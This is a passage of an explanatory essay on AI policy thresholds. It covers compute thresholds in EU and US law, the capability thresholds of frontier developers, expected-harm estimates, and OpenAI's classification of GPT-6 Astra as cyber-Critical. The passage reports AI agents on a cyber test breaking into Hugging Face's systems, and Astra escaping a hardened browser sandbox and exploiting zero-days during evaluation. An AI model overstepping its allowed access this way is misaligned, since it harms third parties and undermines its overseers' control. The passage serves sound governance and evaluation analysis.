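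Critics can fairly call this a moving target. The paper uses that phrase for the gap between AI and human intelligence, and ARC Prize is already considering new tests of open-ended innovation. If every test that a machine passes turns out not to require general intelligence, no result could show that a machine has it.

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that written criteria allow us to notice the movement. Someone who says only that machines lack "real understanding" can keep saying so whatever happens. ARC Prize, by contrast, has kept the same definition while changing its sample of skills, and that definition implies when the search should stop. If the designers can no longer find a skill that people learn more efficiently than the machine does, they will have no grounds for refusing to call it generally intelligent.

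Fixed tests can also show that their designers were wrong. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would keep needing many more moves than people, even in games they could solve. Astra's results contradicted this within six months. Naam could likewise compare METR-based forecasts with OpenAI's data because the forecasters had specified a task length and a success rate. If they had predicted only that AI would soon be "very capable", both they and Naam could have claimed to be right.

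## Compute and capability thresholds in AI policy

Governments and AI companies use thresholds to decide which AI systems need extra precautions. Some laws use a compute threshold, which triggers requirements when the arithmetic used to train a model reaches a set amount. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards.

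A developer can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model almost as reliably as a clerk can weigh a bag. The operations themselves are harmless, so training compute matters only as a proxy for what the finished model can do. Lawmakers care about dangerous abilities, and there is no agreed scale for measuring them.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. So

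training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

An auditor can check this from the hardware. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they need about 69 days to reach the same total. The two methods use different records, so a developer would have to falsify both sets to hide a large run.

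Someone still has to decide which computation to count. The EU's AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition mentions fine-tuning and other later changes to the model, but not synthetic data. Two people counting in good faith could therefore reach different totals for the same model, though the difference would usually matter only near a threshold.

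### The figures in European and American law

The best-known compute thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the United States. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes both as proxies regulators have used for capability.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
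| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year |

Under the EU law, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it, and can change the threshold as technology develops. Florida's courts, by contrast, treated an IQ above 70 as conclusive until *Hall*.

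The American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California and New York use the same threshold in their laws. In California, every developer above the threshold has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

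The revenue test measures whether a company can afford the paperwork. If two companies train identical models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and one earns $600 million a year and the other $400 million, only the first has the heavier duties. This protects smaller companies, but both models pose the same danger to the public.

Llama 3.1 405B is above the European line and below the American ones. Neither figure marks a point at which models become dangerous. When European negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, slightly above it, so the EU line included the leading models of the day. The American order was aimed at the next generation and set its line higher than any publicly known model had reached.

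### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using training compute to choose which models deserve a closer look. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Compute is also easy to measure, hard to reduce without making the model less capable, and possible to estimate before training begins. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can pay for safety tests. Heim and Koessler do not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs.

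Using a threshold to filter which models get tested can save a lot of money. Suppose developers release 2,000 models a year and a thorough safety test costs $500,000. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If only 20 are above the threshold, testing just those would cost $10 million. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is usually much worse than testing a harmless one above it, so a regulator should set a threshold for testing lower than it would set one for a ban.

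### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work well. Better data and methods have let developers get more ability from less training compute. For example, she notes that Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released only a year earlier.

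| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The last row is a harder case for the EU. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model matched leading American models on many tests. By this estimate, it used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and only a third of what would trigger the European presumption.

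As algorithms improve, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold can gain abilities that once required more. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take only 10^24 about 27 months later. Whether a regulator should lower or raise the threshold in response depends on its purpose, which measurements of compute cannot settle. A regulator who thinks that ability dangerous should keep lowering the threshold, while one who wants to examine only the world's leading models should keep raising it, because developers use more compute each year.

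A model's ability also depends on how much compute it uses when it runs, which is not counted in training compute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which AI agents tried to break into a simulated corporate network. Giving the agents 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains did not level off at any point in the tests.

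In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch had to estimate the figures because OpenAI did not publish them. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from additional reasoning training than from a larger initial run. Ranking the two models by compute would therefore probably have placed the less capable one higher. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

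This example weakens the case for ranking models by compute more than the case for using compute as a filter. If both models used more than 10^25 FLOP, as seems likely, the EU's threshold would have covered both. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence for Hooker's argument, since the threshold would not have covered it. The Commission could still designate such a model on other grounds, but only after someone had noticed it.

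Hooker suggests thresholds that change as AI develops and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Such an index would need weights, so it would have the same difficulties as IQ scores. The executive order used a simpler remedy, a lower threshold for biological models, because a given amount of compute can be more dangerous in one field than in another.

### Nvidia's A800 and H800

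The United States has also set thresholds for the chips used for AI. In October 2022 it began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if the chip exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips.

Nvidia's A100 could exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, exactly the threshold for US export controls. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged only 400. It later sold the H800, a similarly slowed version of its newer H100. Both were legal to export, and DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s.

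In October 2023 the United States stopped using the speed of data exchange as a condition, which brought both Nvidia chips under the restrictions. Nvidia's response to the earlier rule was an example of Goodhart's law, but the rule was easier to avoid because it covered only chips that exceeded both of its limits. Nvidia could therefore reduce just one of the two numbers, and it chose the one that mattered less to its customers.

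### How three companies describe danger

Capability thresholds describe the danger itself rather than a proxy for it. The table compares wording from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from early 2026. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it.

| Threshold | Cyber attacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
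| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the finding and use of valuable flaws | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help |
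| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on that scale |
| Anthropic | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons, with a higher level for expert teams |

Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns how much harm would result. A model that automates attacks criminals can already carry out cheaply with other tools might reach OpenAI's High level without adding much expected harm.

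The descriptions are full of vague words. Nobody has fixed how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does define "severe harm", as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so a risk a hundred times too small for OpenAI's definition could still qualify under California's.

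*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its framework used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The reviewers acknowledge that the scores involve judgement, but anyone can read the frameworks and see that the definitions are missing.

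More numbers do not necessarily help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists a threshold from the AI company Magic that applies if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new zero-day flaws. The figure is exact, but to apply it someone would first have to establish what it costs an expert to find a flaw with and without the model.

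A literal reading can also put the line in the wrong place. Anthropic's higher biological threshold applies to models that "significantly help" expert teams make weapons far worse than those behind past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said many models already gave significant help in the literal sense. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably change the wording. So Anthropic was applying a standard that differed from its written one.

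An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a cyber category for the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but left both the exact threshold and the required safeguards undecided. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the category without settling either. The removal did not make the policy less precise, because the old wording did not commit the company to any particular action, but readers could no longer expect a threshold to follow. Jackson and colleagues note that a separate Anthropic document distinguishes levels of cyber risk, though it does not explicitly tie them to thresholds.

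That April, according to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI classed its GPT-5.5 model as High and introduced the safeguards for that level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so outsiders had no written commitment to hold the company to, though it could still choose to take precautions.

### From capability to expected harm

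Anterola and colleagues want companies to share a minimum threshold that outsiders can check. For deliberate misuse, they translate ability into expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack and add up the differences. Then they multiply the total by a factor that depends on how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the model.

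Suppose criminals attempt one type of attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so AI adds $40 million. If limiting access to vetted users reduces the added harm to 5% of that amount, AI adds only $2 million.

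Anterola and colleagues start their own cyber calculation from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To reduce that to $1 billion, a figure they borrow from California's law, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be under public release.

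They present these numbers as an illustration because most of the inputs are their own assumptions. The starting estimate ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result scales with it, from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The calculation leaves out how AI helps defenders. It also compares a yearly total for all attacks with a legal figure for a single incident.

Anterola and colleagues think one conclusion still holds despite all this, that public access exceeds the $1 billion mark. Their total would have to be almost 68 times too high for this to be wrong. But the range reflects uncertainty about only one input. If their assumptions about additional attempts, success rates and harm were each four times too high, the true figure would be close to $1 billion.

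### One success in ten attempts

The proposed cyber threshold is based on the simulated corporate network rather than those dollar figures. An attacker must complete 32 steps to get through the network, and each model may use 100 million tokens per attempt. No model had completed all 32 steps before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues propose that any success rate distinguishable from zero should trigger stronger safeguards. They prefer this to a figure such as 5%, which someone would have to justify.

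They apply the rule to the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, which is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. The threshold is crossed when the lower end is above zero, but with the type of interval they choose, a single success is always enough. For example, 1 success in 10 attempts puts the lower end of the 95% interval at about 0.25%. Since more attempts give more chances for a lucky success, the number of attempts sets the effective cut-off.

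| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

A company that ran only ten attempts would miss a model with a 5% success rate more often than not. Anterola and colleagues insist that testers fix the number of attempts in advance, so that a company can't stop early when the results suit it, but they don't say what the number should be. They could instead require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%. With ten attempts, a model would then need three successes, and GPT-5.5 would fall short. That rule guards against luck, but it reintroduces the 5% figure, which they hoped not to have to defend.

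### Why the method gives no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues found that they could not set a comparable threshold for biological weapons. An attacker has to complete a series of stages, including planning, obtaining materials, producing the weapon and releasing it. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success at the earlier ones.

Suppose a biological attack has five stages, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The overall chance is 1 in 4,000. If AI provides all the information needed for the first and third stages, their chances rise to 1, but the overall chance rises only to 1 in 1,000. If AI also raises one of the practical stages from 0.1 to 0.5, the overall chance becomes 1 in 200. A model can therefore do very well on tests of biological knowledge without making an attack likely, as long as the practical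 stages remain difficult.

The difficulty of the practical barriers is disputed. An attacker with two independent ways through a stage, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 19% chance of getting through. Automated laboratories may also let computers supply practical skill. Anterola and colleagues therefore think the reassurance these barriers offer may not last.

They could not estimate the chances reliably, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are almost no outcomes to compare with a forecast. For cybercrime, a bad estimate will eventually conflict with the records of real attacks. Existing experiments on biology measure only part of the problem. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, for example, teams planned attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and language models of the time, and the plans made with language models were not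 significantly more viable.

Anthropic tested how much its models improved people's written laboratory plans, and decided beforehand that a doubling of the plans' scores would be a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell whether the true factor for Opus 4.5 was below 2, or whether Opus 4.6 was really less helpful.

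Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological threshold should look like but do not propose one for use now. The threshold would apply when experts estimate, with stated uncertainty, that a model substantially raises the chances of success at the practical stages, but nobody has yet collected those estimates.

### OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI describes its thresholds in words, but its procedure includes numbers. Under the 2025 framework, automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask for deeper tests and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. The finding also reflects "holistic judgment", which is similar to how the appeals court described its approach in Smith's case.

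GPT-6 Astra was a test case for this procedure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, based on tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, though it had not concluded that the model was at that level.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use before it had an answer. The pressure had grown in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. It was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical, so the agents that broke in were running on models without that classification.

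On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. It also estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity. These precautions would have been largely wasted if Astra had turned out to be well below the threshold.

Rudner's argument explains why precautions could still be sensible when a company is unsure whether a model is Critical. If treating a Critical model as safe would be 19 times as bad as taking needless precautions, the company should take precautions unless it is more than 95% sure that the model is below the Critical threshold. The phrase "cannot rule out" expresses that kind of test, but OpenAI gave no percentage, so the new category also has a vague boundary.

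On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two zero-day flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

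This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it less clearly fits the wording. The first condition requires exploits of every severity in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples involve only a few products. The second requires new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, and someone must decide whether compromising one computer through its browser is a complete attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had paraphrased the first condition without "many" or "all severity levels", and Astra met that looser version more clearly.

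OpenAI would have been reckless to exclude Astra from the category because it had broken into too few products. The description was meant to identify a danger, and the experts had seen that danger. But the same freedom of judgement would have let a less cautious company decide that a few products were not "many".

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model classified as Critical until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. By 1 September OpenAI had delayed parts of the work but continued others under stricter controls, and had judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. The announcement describes those safeguards but sets no general standard for later Critical models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release two days later.

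Most of the precautions were already in place, so less depended on the final verdict than the framework suggests. OpenAI had responded in stages as the evidence grew, which is close to what Kolber recommends for punishment. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits on access to Astra would also block some legitimate work on finding and fixing flaws.

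### Margins, indicators and outside assessors

One reply to these difficulties is that a threshold only has to identify which models to examine. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on that ground, and Jackson and colleagues also want thresholds to identify models that need closer scrutiny. An error then does less harm, because an expert can still clear a harmless model. But models below the threshold escape this scrutiny, and whoever examines the rest must eventually decide whether to release them.

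A safety margin helps when tests underestimate a model. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Models can also improve between tests. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and a company tests every two months. The ability can grow by about 41% between tests, so the company should act at roughly 70% of the level it considers dangerous. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. However, margins lead to more precautions for models that turn out to be safe, and they are hard to set for thresholds written only in words.

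Using several indicators makes a rule less dependent on one bad proxy. Toh and Jain would classify a system by its capability, its autonomy, the field in which it operates, and its purpose and safety record, and the most worrying of these would decide the result. Nvidia could not have escaped such a rule by lowering one number. But adding indicators also increases false alarms. If each of four independent indicators wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems, about 19% will be flagged by at least one.

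Neither remedy deals with the fact that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent experts with access to confidential information should check such claims, so that companies don't mark "their own homework". They distinguish four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Because auditors paid by the company may also hesitate to displease it, they propose disclosing financial ties and looking for other ways to fund the work.

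Outside assessors would make it harder for a company to interpret "many" to suit itself. But they could not determine how many systems count as "many", because nobody has set a number. Anterola and colleagues also note that an agreed minimum could not be enforced until some institution had the power to compel audits and punish violations. California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer with a weaker framework can be penalised for less.

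Scheduled revision addresses thresholds that become outdated. The EU can change its compute figure, and OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework. Brundage and colleagues go further for audit findings, and propose that these lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For example, a test of a model's cyber skills might no longer count once the developer gave the model new tools.

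Companies can also revise a threshold to escape it when it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. If companies publish the old wording, the new wording and their reasons together, outsiders can at least see whether the threshold has become stricter or looser.
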